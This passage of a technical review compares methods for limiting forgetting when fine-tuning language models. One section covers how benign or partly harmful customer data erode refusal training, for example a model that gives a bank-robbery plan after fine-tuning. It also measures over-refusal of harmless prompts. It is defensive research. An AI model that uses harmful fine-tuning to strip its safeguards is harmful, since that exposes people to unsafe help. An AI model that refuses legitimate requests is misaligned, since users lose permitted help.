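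Their own method, SVC, begins by splitting each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts, $W=\sum_i\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$. In each part, $v_i$ is an input direction, $u_i$ is an output direction and $\sigma_i$ is a strength. SVC trains all the strengths but only a selection of the directions. It estimates how much changing each pair of directions would help the new task, and how much the change would disturb the layer's output on general text:

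$$C=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{general text}}\lVert\Delta W x\rVert^2$$

Gradient projection memory forces this quantity nearly to zero, while SVC uses it to rank the directions and then trains the chosen ones freely. The general text is 20,000 web passages and 10,000 Python files.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on the first of three task orders. The accuracy columns are in per cent, and backward transfer is in points. The task average uses accuracy for some tasks and text-overlap scores for others.

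| | Mathematics | Programming | Average on the eight tasks | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard full fine-tuning | 2.9 | 0.0 | 39.2 | −10.7 |
| EWC | 3.3 | 0.0 | 33.0 | −10.1 |
| GEM | 3.3 | 0.0 | 39.4 | −10.2 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 3.0 | 0.0 | 33.1 | −9.9 |
| Replay during training | 3.1 | 0.0 | 45.5 | −2.0 |
| LoRA | 44.2 | 28.1 | 46.0 | −4.4 |
| O-LoRA | 42.8 | 26.8 | 39.7 | −7.2 |
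| SVC | 51.6 | 30.5 | 49.6 | −0.9 |

The comparison does not establish that the older constraints are useless for language models. GEM's memory held examples only from earlier tasks in the sequence, so it had none representing the model's mathematics or programming abilities before fine-tuning. EWC, GEM, Learning without Forgetting and replay also trained all the weights, as standard fine-tuning did, whereas LoRA trained small additions to two kinds of weight matrix. The scores near zero came from training all the weights and those above 40 came from LoRA, whatever the constraint. EWC and Learning without Forgetting each ran at one fixed strength, and EWC's results are so close to those of standard fine-tuning that its penalty was probably too weak to matter. Scholz and colleagues got very different results from EWC after tuning its strength.

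GEM's weak backward transfer is harder to excuse, because here its memory did cover the abilities being measured. Compared with standard fine-tuning, GEM improved backward transfer by only half a point, while replay with about ten stored examples per task improved it by almost nine. Chaudhry and colleagues' results on images would lead us to expect replay to do better. Wang and colleagues also trained every method with Adam, which could have undone many of GEM's corrections. Comparing GEM with the projection applied before Adam's rescaling and after it would show how much of the failure comes from the optimiser.

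In twelve comparisons with plain LoRA, covering four models and three task orders, O-LoRA had better backward transfer in seven, a higher mathematics test score in five, and a lower average score on the new tasks in eleven. Keeping the updates perpendicular seems to have made the new tasks harder to learn without reliably protecting the old abilities, although a different penalty strength might have worked better.

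To test more directly whether the direction of an update matters, Wang and colleagues trained equal numbers of directions from the most disruptive, middle and least disruptive parts of their ranking. Mathematics scores were 2.7%, 44.1% and 51.4%, respectively, and averages on the eight tasks were 29.3%, 48.0% and 51.1%. The directions that disturbed general text least preserved the most ability and gave the best results on the new tasks. Training only these directions matched the full method on mathematics and slightly beat it on the eight tasks, which suggests that most of SVC's advantage comes from its estimate of disruption rather than its estimate of benefit.

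## Preserving safety training while fine-tuning

Developers usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before releasing it. Fine-tuning can undo some of this training even when the new data are harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The model refused to explain how to rob a bank before this fine-tuning, but responded to the same request with a plan afterward. When it was instead given the same amount of training on grade-school mathematics, it still refused.

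Fine-tuning on Alpaca can weaken a model's refusals even though the dataset doesn't present crimes such as robbery as acceptable. Its examples overwhelmingly show a model doing what the user asked, and a loss computed only on such examples doesn't rise when the model stops refusing other requests.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats preserving safety training as a continual-learning problem with two tasks. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service first trains a model on safety data, then on whatever a customer uploads. Because the company has the safety data and can test refusals before and after fine-tuning, the old task is much better defined than when the aim is to preserve everything from pre-training. However, the customer's data may include harmful examples, which contradict the safety training.

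### What the model loses

A model that refuses less often may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but comply anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues fitted probes (linear classifiers on a model's internal activations) to eight original models with 8 to 32 billion weights, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. In 84 of these, fine-tuning had raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 points.

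At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests about as well in every fine-tuned version as in the original. But at the last token before the answer, they kept a median of 38% of the original separation in models whose refusals had weakened, and 87% in the others.

It therefore seems unlikely that refusals weaken because the model forgets what counts as harmful. However, a probe can show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. When refusals had weakened, the separation at the request also fell to a median of 84% on requests from other sources. If the model keeps the distinction and only stops acting on it, a few safety examples might be enough to preserve refusals.

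The effect also depended on the kind of training data. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven main models, and fine-tuning on Dolly, another general instruction dataset, did so in 18. Mathematics data weakened them in only one model, and medical exam questions in none.

### Results with harmless customer data

Alssum and colleagues started with base models, which had no safety training, and trained each on 10,000 prompts, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that looked harmful. They then used LoRA to teach LLaMA2-7B one of three tasks: grade-school mathematics, judging the sentiment of film reviews, or writing Python. The methods with a memory stored safety examples equal to 5% of the task data, or 250 examples for mathematics and sentiment and 500 for code.

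Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. They averaged it over three sets of requests and used another language model, Llama Guard 3, as the judge. The table gives all results in per cent:

| | Mathematics: attack success | Mathematics: task score | Sentiment: attack success | Sentiment: task score | Code: attack success | Code: task score |
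|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |

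MagMax merges the safety-trained and fine-tuned models. Refresh learning first makes the model unlearn a little, then replays safety examples. The version of Learning without Forgetting used here keeps the model's final internal activations on the customer's data close to their values before fine-tuning, rather than doing this for its output probabilities.

The three methods that use a memory (A-GEM, DER and refresh learning) kept attack success below 2% on every task. On mathematics, DER lost 2.8 points in task score and A-GEM lost 2.2, although Alssum and colleagues report a loss of less than 2 points for both. With only 500 test questions, differences of that size could be due to chance.

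EWC failed on both mathematics and code. Attack success was still 44.8% after training on mathematics, so the penalty was too weak. On code, the task score fell from 20.7% to 8.5%, which suggests that the penalty was too strong or protected the wrong weights. Alssum and colleagues used the same training settings for every task. EWC might have done better with a penalty strength tuned for each task, as it did in the translation experiments of Scholz and colleagues.

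The 66.0% for standard fine-tuning on mathematics also looks surprising, given that Cao and colleagues found that mathematics rarely weakened refusals. The most likely reasons for the difference are the depth of the safety training and the length of fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned released chat models for 200 steps, while Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned lightly safety-trained base models for about 3,000 steps. The absolute numbers in *Unforgotten Safety* may therefore overstate the danger to a commercial chat model.

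### When the customer's data are harmful

When 10% of the customer's data was harmful, standard fine-tuning gave attack success rates of 77% to 87% on LLaMA2-7B. A-GEM was less effective than before, with rates of 7% to 17%, while DER's rates stayed between 2% and 6%. On mathematics, DER's rate stayed at or below 4.8% even when 30% of the data was harmful. With 10% harmful data, DER's rates were also low on the other two models, at 7.1% on Mistral-7B and 4.0% on Gemma-2B, and its mathematics scores were close to or above those of standard fine-tuning.

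DER was effective even with a small memory. Reducing it from 250 stored examples to 50 raised attack success on mathematics only from 2.3% to 3.5%. Plain replay, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data without using stored output scores, gave most of the same protection, keeping attack success between 5.8% and 7.2%.

Learning without Forgetting failed to preserve safety when a fifth of the data were harmful, and attack success on mathematics rose to 55.6%. It has no safety memory, and on a harmful example the new-task loss and the penalty pull the model in opposite directions. The failure may also have begun at a lower share of harmful data than the results suggest, because one set of figures may be a copying error. On all three tasks, its reported attack success rates are identical to one decimal place with harmless data and with a tenth harmful, which would be a strange coincidence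 in separate runs.

Measurements by Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) help explain A-GEM's difficulty. *SafeGrad* measures the cosine of the angle between the gradient on a customer's data and the gradient on refusal examples, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine was 0.02 when the customer's data were entirely harmless, −0.05 when a quarter were harmful and −0.16 when all were.

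An average near zero probably means some batches of harmless data help refusals and others harm them. A-GEM removes the harmful part of an update and keeps the helpful part, so the loss on stored refusals should tend to fall. This may be why A-GEM did so well on harmless data.

When the fine-tuning data is harmful, most batches produce updates that weaken refusals, but A-GEM removes only the component of each update that conflicts with the average gradient on the stored examples. When the cosine between the fine-tuning gradient and that average is −0.16, the projection shortens the update by only 1.3%. The remaining update can still teach the model to comply with requests that the stored examples don't represent.

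For example, suppose the safety loss over all harmful requests has a gradient of $(1,1)$, a batch from the memory has a gradient of $(1,0)$, and a harmful customer example has a gradient of $(-1,-1)$. A-GEM projects the customer gradient to $(0,-1)$, whose inner product with the full safety gradient is −1, compared with −2 without the projection. The update therefore still does half the damage to safety, and each harmful batch adds more.

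SafeGrad (Yi et al.) makes the same projection, then adds the gradient of its safety loss, a KL penalty on the stored safety examples. In the example, this gives $(1,-1)$, whose inner product with the full safety gradient is zero.

Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad by training Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 sentiment examples, with another 100 safety examples available. As they raised the share of harmful examples in the training data from 5% to 25%, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.1% to 37.5% when they simply mixed in the safety examples, but never exceeded 4.4% with SafeGrad. Average task accuracy was 93.7% with SafeGrad and 94.3% with standard fine-tuning.

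This doesn't show that the projection was responsible. SafeGrad gives the safety gradient a weight of 1 at every step, while mixing 100 examples into 1,000 gives it a weight of about 0.1. A fairer test would compare SafeGrad with replay that uses the same weight and the same KL loss.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can have a low attack success rate because it refuses too many requests. Alssum and colleagues therefore also tested harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions that contain alarming words. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, models trained with DER refused 14.4% of these prompts after training on mathematics, 8.9% after sentiment and 16.1% after code. Models trained with standard fine-tuning refused about 1%, but they also complied with most harmful requests.

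They did not report how often the safety-trained model refused such prompts before the customer's training, so it is unclear whether DER caused these refusals or preserved them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) make that comparison in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained two released chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on code completion, German summaries and science questions in turn. For each task, they mixed 500 safety examples into 5,000 task examples. Plain replay used the supplied answers, DER used the original model's raw scores, and DER++ used both.

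The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts were chosen because models tend to refuse them.

| | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: harmless prompts refused | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
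| Plain replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| DER | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| DER++ | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

DER kept each model close to its starting point, including its faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Plain replay made Mistral far safer than it was originally, but also made it refuse two thirds of the harmless prompts. Plain replay thus acted as further safety training, and the supplied answers determined what the model learned. If DER behaved the same way in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, many of the DER-trained models' refusals probably predated the customer's training.

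Llama already refuses so many OR-Bench-Hard prompts that the rate has little room to rise, so XSTest, an easier set of harmless prompts, gives a clearer comparison. The original Llama refused 4.8% of the XSTest prompts. Plain replay raised this rate to 24.9% and DER++ raised it to 10.5%, while DER lowered it slightly to 4.5%.

None of this showed in the task scores. Mistral's final code scores ranged only from 53.2 to 54.1 across the four methods. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado raised the share of harmless prompts among the examples stored in the DER++ memory from 30% to 50%, in two task orders on Mistral, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell by 11 to 15 points and attack success rose by 1 to 6 points.

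### Safety examples written by the model

Someone who downloads a chat model rarely has its original safety data. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, get around this by having the model write its own. Their method has four steps:

1. Prompt the model to produce requests that it would have refused, in each of 38 areas such as fraud, weapons and privacy.
2. Discard requests that are near-duplicates, off topic, or unusually predictable or unpredictable as text.
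3. Have the model answer the remaining requests, and use a separate safety model to flag unsafe answers.
4. Have the model replace each flagged answer with a refusal.

The generated examples then make up 10% of the fine-tuning data, with rewritten and originally safe answers in equal numbers where possible. Producing them took about 13 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five tasks, covering mathematics, commonsense and medical questions. The table shows the average share of unsafe answers on four safety tests, in per cent:

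| | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | With generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.4 | 16.4 | 10.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 |

Every model ended up safer than it started, so the method did more than preserve existing behaviour. On Llama, most of the gain came from replacing unsafe answers in the generated data with refusals. With the data unedited, the model's rate of unsafe answers was 5.9%, hardly better than with standard fine-tuning. Removing the unsafe answers from the data lowered the rate to 5.0%, and replacing them with refusals lowered it to 0.6%.

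Because OLMo 2's developers have published its original safety data, Fang and colleagues could compare that data directly with the generated examples. The rate was 0.6% with the original data and 0.5% with the generated examples. Public safety datasets were less reliable substitutes. Aegis helped three of the models but made OLMo slightly worse. Mixing in BeaverTails raised Llama's rate to 31.6%, even though the researchers had removed the answers labelled unsafe.

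More safety data did not always help. When generated examples made up 30% of the training data for mathematics, Llama gave unsafe answers to 8.1% of one set of jailbreak prompts, compared with 0.9% when they made up 10%. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much generated text adds noise. There may also have been too few rewritten refusals for the larger share, since fewer than a tenth of the model's answers were unsafe to begin with.

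Task accuracy mostly changed by less than a percentage point, but Mistral's fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on pronoun questions and from 56.9% to 52.7% on medical ones. Fang and colleagues did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests, which is a serious gap because their method trains on so many refusals. One of their examples of an unsafe answer is Llama agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many users would consider that request legitimate, and training a model to refuse it could make it less useful.

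### Choosing training examples by their gradients

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* needs no safety data and instead leaves out the training examples most likely to weaken refusals. For each batch, the method discards examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the average. It then calculates each remaining example's gradient size and trains only on the examples closest to the median size, about a fifth of the original batch.

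The researchers used LoRA to train three chat models on Dolly, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in sequence. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four stages and three random seeds, in per cent:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
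| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Selection by gradient | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Selecting examples at random also lowered attack success, so some of the benefit probably comes from training on less data. But selecting by gradient size clearly helped more, especially on Qwen 2.5. Its advantage over O-LoRA is less certain, because attack success rates varied widely between training stages. EWC made Llama less safe only on HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests, although the paper's text states this without that limit. On HarmBench, attack success rose from 27.8% to 31.0% with EWC and fell to 5.0% with selection by gradient.

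Large gradients mostly came from examples with very short answers. In a sample from Dolly, answers averaged 11.5 tokens in the high-gradient group and 54.6 in the middle group. A chat model tends to write at length, so a one-word answer requires a large change in its output. But short answers can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on medical multiple-choice questions did not weaken refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments.

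Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients gave even lower attack success, at 3.0% to 13.3%, but reduced average task scores by 0.8 to 1.9 points compared with the middle group. The method increases training compute by 51%. Neither its evaluation nor GR-SAP's measured refusals of harmless prompts.

### How much refusal tests can show

The choice of judge can change these results considerably. Fang and colleagues used two safety models to score a Mistral model's answers before fine-tuning it. WildGuard labelled 37.3% of the answers unsafe on average, and Llama Guard 3 labelled 23.6%. On one of the four test sets, the figures were 31.4% and 8.9%. Comparisons between methods scored by the same judge are therefore more trustworthy than absolute rates, and rates from different papers are hardly comparable.

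Safety results also vary by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated a fine-tuning run with different random seeds, harmful compliance typically varied by 5 points and sometimes by as much as 26. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found surprisingly large differences after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A lead of one or two points in a single run, such as DER's over refresh learning or the reverse, is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

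A low attack success rate can also reflect incompetence, because a judge may count a model's answers as safe when fine-tuning has merely left it unable to write coherently. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) argues for measuring safety and capability together, and shows that conclusions about fine-tuning can change with the safety benchmark and the judge. Most of the tests here also use fixed requests, whereas a determined attacker would adapt the wording to the model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado caution that their results do not establish resistance to such attacks.

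The models in *Unforgotten Safety* date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 7 billion weights. Newer and larger models have the same weakness, although it may be milder. Cao and colleagues found that LoRA training on instruction data raised harmful compliance in Qwen3 32B from 2.1% to between 13% and 22%. Full fine-tuning raised it more, from 3.1% to between 41% and 71% in Qwen3 8B. But they tested no remedies, so we don't know whether DER and A-GEM would work as well on these models, or on models that reason at length before answering.

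## Whether constraints improve the trade-off or only choose a point on it

A fine-tuned model may forget less simply because it has learned less of the new task. A constraint improves the trade-off only if the model forgets less and still reaches the same new-task score. Papers often show the first and claim the second. Take these invented results, in points:

| | Gain on the new task | Loss of general ability |
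|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 20 | 8 |
| Standard fine-tuning, lower learning rate | 14 | 3 |
| Method A | 14 | 4 |
| Method B | 19 | 3 |

Method A is slightly worse than simply lowering the learning rate, which gives the same gain with less forgetting, although method A appears to halve forgetting when compared with the first row. Linear interpolation between the two standard runs gives a loss of about 7 for a gain of 19. Method B achieves that gain with a loss of only 3, so it probably improves the trade-off.

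To tell whether a constraint improves the trade-off or only chooses a point on it, researchers have to compare runs that score the same on the new task, so they need a trade-off curve for standard fine-tuning too. They can trace one by lowering the learning rate, which takes no extra memory or old data. Saving the model every few hundred steps also gives a curve from a single run, though a rough one, because a run planned to be short would have reduced its learning rate sooner. Each method should also get a similar number of attempts, since the best of twenty runs will beat a single run partly by luck.

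Few experiments fully meet this standard. LaLoRA comes fairly close, because it beat a uniform penalty by almost 6 points on mathematics at equal retention. The weakest KL penalty that Riemer and colleagues tried did not reduce the new-task gain, but they used only one learning rate.

### Constraints that slide along one curve

A sceptic might say that most constraints are roundabout ways of training less. In a simple case this is exactly true. In the earlier example of EWC with two weights, the old loss is $5\theta_1^2+0.05\theta_2^2$ and the new loss is $\tfrac12[(\theta_1-1)^2+(\theta_2-1)^2]$. Standard fine-tuning starts at $(0,0)$ and moves both weights equally, so stopping early leaves the model at some point $(s,s)$. A lower learning rate, a uniform penalty, and averaging the original and fine-tuned weights all lead to points on the same line, where

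$$L_{\text{old}}=5.05\,s^2,\qquad L_{\text{new}}=(1-s)^2$$

Each method's strength setting only selects $s$. EWC's solutions are off the line because EWC restrains $\theta_1$ much more than $\theta_2$. When the loss on the new task is 0.417, the loss on the old task is 0.083 with EWC and 0.63 with any of the other methods.

Real networks are more complicated, and these four methods would trace somewhat different trade-off curves. But none of them uses information about which weights the old abilities depend on, so there is no particular reason to expect a large improvement from them.

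In March 2026, Thede and colleagues similarly concluded that global constraints such as LoRA and model merging cannot separate learning from forgetting. They fine-tuned medium-sized models on 60,000 instruction examples, half of them legal. For merging, they combined each fine-tuned model with the original using TIES, which keeps only the largest weight changes, and varied the fine-tuned model's share. For LoRA, they varied the rank at a fixed learning rate. With both methods, the settings that gave better legal scores also caused more forgetting on average.

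The evidence doesn't establish that constraints only choose a point on the trade-off. As Scholz and colleagues point out, any method with a continuous strength setting produces a curve between the original model and standard fine-tuning. Even an excellent method would show a trade-off as its strength varied. A method improves the trade-off if its curve lies above the others, but the main comparison by Thede and colleagues includes standard fine-tuning only as a single reference point. Their comparison also provides little evidence about EWC, which treats weights differently according to their importance. In their results, neither merging nor changing the rank preserved everything while keeping the full gain in legal skill.

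The same study gives a reason to doubt that general data alone will preserve a model's abilities. Half of the fine-tuning mixture was already general instruction data, which amounted to heavy replay with substitute examples. Removing that half helped some abilities and harmed others. Replacing the legal mixture with an equal amount of general data from Tülu 3 didn't consistently reduce forgetting. Thede and colleagues infer that the narrowness of the legal data was not the main cause of the forgetting.

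The finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning (Biderman et al., 2024) doesn't show whether LoRA improves the trade-off, because we would see the same result if both methods lay on one curve. The paper's trade-off curves favoured LoRA on one task and full fine-tuning on another, so they don't settle the question either.

### When LoRA is worse on both measures

LoRA can even leave a model below the trade-off curve of standard fine-tuning. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026) taught a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model the contents of 178 official clinical guidelines. They had other language models rewrite the guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopedia-style articles, and questions with answers. One model wrote the smaller version of the training data, and four wrote the larger version, which had about 70 million tokens.

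They measured learning with true-or-false statements and open questions about the guidelines. For forgetting, they averaged five other tests, which covered medicine and general knowledge in Portuguese as well as instruction following. The replay runs mixed in an equal amount of web text, mostly in English. All scores are in per cent:

| | True-or-false | Open questions | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
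| Original model | 59.4 | 27.9 | 68.8 |
| One writer: full fine-tuning | 69.6 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| One writer: LoRA | 67.2 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| One writer: replay | 63.8 | 65.6 | 67.4 |
| Four writers: full fine-tuning | 71.1 | 86.3 | 64.1 |
| Four writers: LoRA | 70.3 | 77.1 | 61.1 |
| Four writers: replay | 69.2 | 80.0 | 64.3 |

LoRA learned less and forgot more at both data sizes. Full fine-tuning on the larger dataset even beat LoRA on the smaller one in all three columns.

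Replay helped slightly, and only at the smaller scale. There it preserved an extra half point of other abilities but lost 5.8 points on the true-or-false statements, which could easily be just a different point on the same trade-off curve. With four writers, it lost 6.3 points on the open questions and preserved almost nothing extra. Abonizio and colleagues suggest replaying Portuguese text instead of English web pages, which seems sensible because English web pages poorly represent the abilities that most of their tests measure.

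To explain LoRA's poor result, they cite research on "intruder dimensions", which are strong new directions in a weight matrix, nearly perpendicular to those of the original model. These appear under LoRA and can interfere with unrelated tasks, but they did not check whether their own model had them. A simpler explanation is that the LoRA settings were bad. They do not report the rank or learning rate for this comparison, and LoRA usually needs a different learning rate from full fine-tuning. Scholz and colleagues, for example, used one ten times higher for LoRA.

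The translation experiments gave mixed results. When Scholz and colleagues trained the 1-billion-weight Llama model on Arabic, their best LoRA setting scored 83.2 for translation and 36.5 for general ability. Standard fine-tuning scored 84.3 and 36.8, so LoRA was again slightly worse on both. On the 8-billion-weight model in Spanish, LoRA kept 5.5 points more general ability than standard fine-tuning, with almost equal translation quality. That advantage shrinks to 2.1 points without DROP, the reading-comprehension test with erratic scores.

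LoRA saves memory, but its effect on forgetting seems to depend on the task and the settings, so a low rank may not protect the model's old abilities.

### Why elastic weight consolidation ranks first in one study and poorly in another

In the translation study, EWC had the best trade-off between translation quality and general ability. In the safety study by Alssum and colleagues, it allowed more harmful answers than any other continual-learning method after training on mathematics, and had the lowest task score after training on code. The two studies differed in several ways at once:

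| | Scholz and colleagues | Alssum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | All | LoRA with rank 8 |
| Old data for the importance estimate | General instructions | Safety examples |
| Penalty strength | Several values tried | No value or search reported |
| Ability to protect | Mathematics, code, reading and others | Refusing harmful requests |

No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so what follows is inference.

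The first possible explanation is that Alssum and colleagues used one penalty strength for every task, which could make their penalty seem too weak for mathematics and too strong for code. Scholz and colleagues trained 95 configurations of the small model across three languages and all their methods. The best penalty strength $\lambda$ for EWC was 100 in Amharic but 1,000 in Arabic and Spanish, though the Amharic run also used a larger sample to estimate importance. If the best strength can differ tenfold between languages, it could easily differ as much between mathematics and code.

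Whether a constraint improves the trade-off probably also depends on which ability it is meant to preserve. The best evidence is from the translation study, where a model trained with EWC kept its general ability but lost control over formality and grammatical gender, even though $\lambda$ and the importance estimates were the same for both. Scholz and colleagues think the model lost these controls because translation training keeps updating the weights behind them. Refusals may be vulnerable for a similar reason. Whether a model refuses or complies depends heavily on how it begins its reply, and every ordinary fine-tuning example trains it to begin by complying.

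Yi and colleagues found some evidence against this. The gradients from harmless data and from refusal examples were almost perpendicular on average, so harmless training did not consistently push against refusals. But perpendicular gradients can still involve large changes to the same weights, which would strain an EWC penalty.

Low-rank training is a weaker explanation, since penalties on low-rank updates worked well in both LaLoRA and EWC-LoRA. But a penalty on the two LoRA matrices separately can miss much of the change in their product, and Alssum and colleagues do not specify whether they applied theirs this way. The data used to estimate importance could also have contributed. Safety training on thousands of refusals may have left the model very confident on such examples, and confident examples contribute little to the empirical Fisher.

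A method's ranking also depends on which methods it is compared with. The safety study compared EWC with methods that stored examples from the dataset used for safety training, and DER also stored the model's own outputs on those examples. The translation study took its replay data from Tülu 3, which Meta did not use to train Llama, so replaying it with the ordinary loss partly taught the model to answer like a different one. Replay also took 53.5 hours, compared with 16.9 for standard fine-tuning on the same number of graphics processors, and preserved less general ability than EWC.

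A fairly small experiment could separate the main explanations. It would repeat the safety study at several values of $\lambda$, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and measure mathematics or general knowledge as well as refusals. If a well-tuned penalty preserved knowledge but not refusals, the kind of ability being preserved would be the better explanation.

The translation result is the strongest evidence that a constraint can improve the trade-off, but the standard fine-tuning it was compared with may have moved the weights further than necessary. Scholz and colleagues list one learning rate for full fine-tuning and trained for one full pass over the data. In Spanish, the 8-billion-weight model gained only one COMET point from a million sentence pairs, so it may have learned nearly everything useful well before training ended. Averaging its weights equally with those of a model trained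 on general instructions and control examples left translation quality unchanged, which also suggests that the weights had moved too far.

Stopping earlier might therefore have preserved some general ability without hurting performance on the fine-tuning task. It probably would not have matched EWC, which kept 3.6 points more than weight averaging did, or about 2 points more if DROP is excluded. Still, an early-stopping curve would have been easy to add and would have made the case for EWC much stronger.

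### Learning from the model's own answers

A different approach changes the answers the model trains on. Standard fine-tuning uses answers that people or other models wrote in advance. In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it produces during training. Reinforcement learning usually works this way.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and the original model gives A 30% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer the other 60%. Of all the models that always answer correctly, the one closest to the original keeps A and B in the same proportion, at 75% and 25%. Its KL divergence from the original, with the fine-tuned model as the first argument, is $\log(1/0.4)=0.92$. If the training data always give B as the answer, standard fine-tuning pushes B towards 100%, where the divergence is $\log(1/0.1)=2.30$. Reinforcement learning rewards A as well as B, and the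 model already produces A more often, so it tends to settle on a solution closer to the original model.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether this reduces forgetting. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and reinforces the better ones, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared trade-off curves, which makes this a fairer test than most. With reinforcement learning, scores on earlier abilities stayed almost level as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar new-task scores only with substantial forgetting, and the gap was widest in mathematics.

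The reward itself does not seem essential. In their experiment with handwritten digits, Shenfeld and colleagues also used ordinary supervised learning to train a network on answers from one already trained with reinforcement learning, and it matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing*, by Chen and colleagues, likewise attributes the benefit to on-policy data. It reports that REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, can resist forgetting equally well. Supervised training on new answers generated at the start of each pass also reduced forgetting, without the need to generate new ones at every step.

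It also reports that the model forgot severely when trained only on answers it had generated before fine-tuning began. This is harder to explain, because correct answers from the original model should be samples from something close to the nearest perfect solution, so the argument above would predict little forgetting. Perhaps repeated training on a limited sample teaches the model those particular answers instead of the whole distribution. Comparing training on one large sample with several passes over a small one would test this.

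Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. Scholz and colleagues note that *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, by Luo and colleagues, reported substantial forgetting after reinforcement learning on a series of multimodal reasoning tasks. A series is a harder test than a single task because small shifts on each task could add up. When Thede and colleagues ran GRPO on legal data, average forgetting was low, but some models became noticeably worse at abilities such as following formats and keeping track of a conversation.

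The researchers also found low forgetting with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Under matched conditions, abilities fell by 2.7% on average with DPO and 12.7% with ordinary instruction training. But these figures measure only retention, so they can't show that DPO has a better trade-off.

On-policy training also needs a model that already gives a good answer some of the time. In the Brazilian study, Abonizio and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the original Qwen model, with a reward for judging guideline statements correctly. Accuracy on open questions rose only from 27.9% to 29.4%, while training on the rewritten guidelines raised it as high as 86.3%. Reinforcement learning after that training raised the true-or-false score from 71.1% to 83.9%. A model can't discover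 a drug's official dosage by practising answers, so on-policy training can't replace methods that protect a model while it learns new facts.

Self-distillation may be a compromise, because the copy that guides the model has seen the correct answer. In Joshi and colleagues' bar exam experiment, it gained more than twice as much as standard fine-tuning when both were allowed to lose up to 3 points of general ability. That is a good result against a tuned baseline, but we can't infer from it how self-distillation would compare with tuned EWC or replay. Shenfeld and colleagues' curves for language models have a similar limitation, since they compare reinforcement learning only with supervised fine-tuning.

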